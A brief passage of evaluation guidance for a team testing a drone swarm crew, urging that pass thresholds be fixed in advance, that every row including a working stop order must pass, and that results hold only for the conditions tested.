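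The team should write down its thresholds before the first test so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It should also require a pass in every row, since good situation awareness cannot make up for a stop order that does not work. A pass covers only the conditions tested, so if the crew passed with twenty drones in daylight, the mission commander has no evidence for authorising forty at night.
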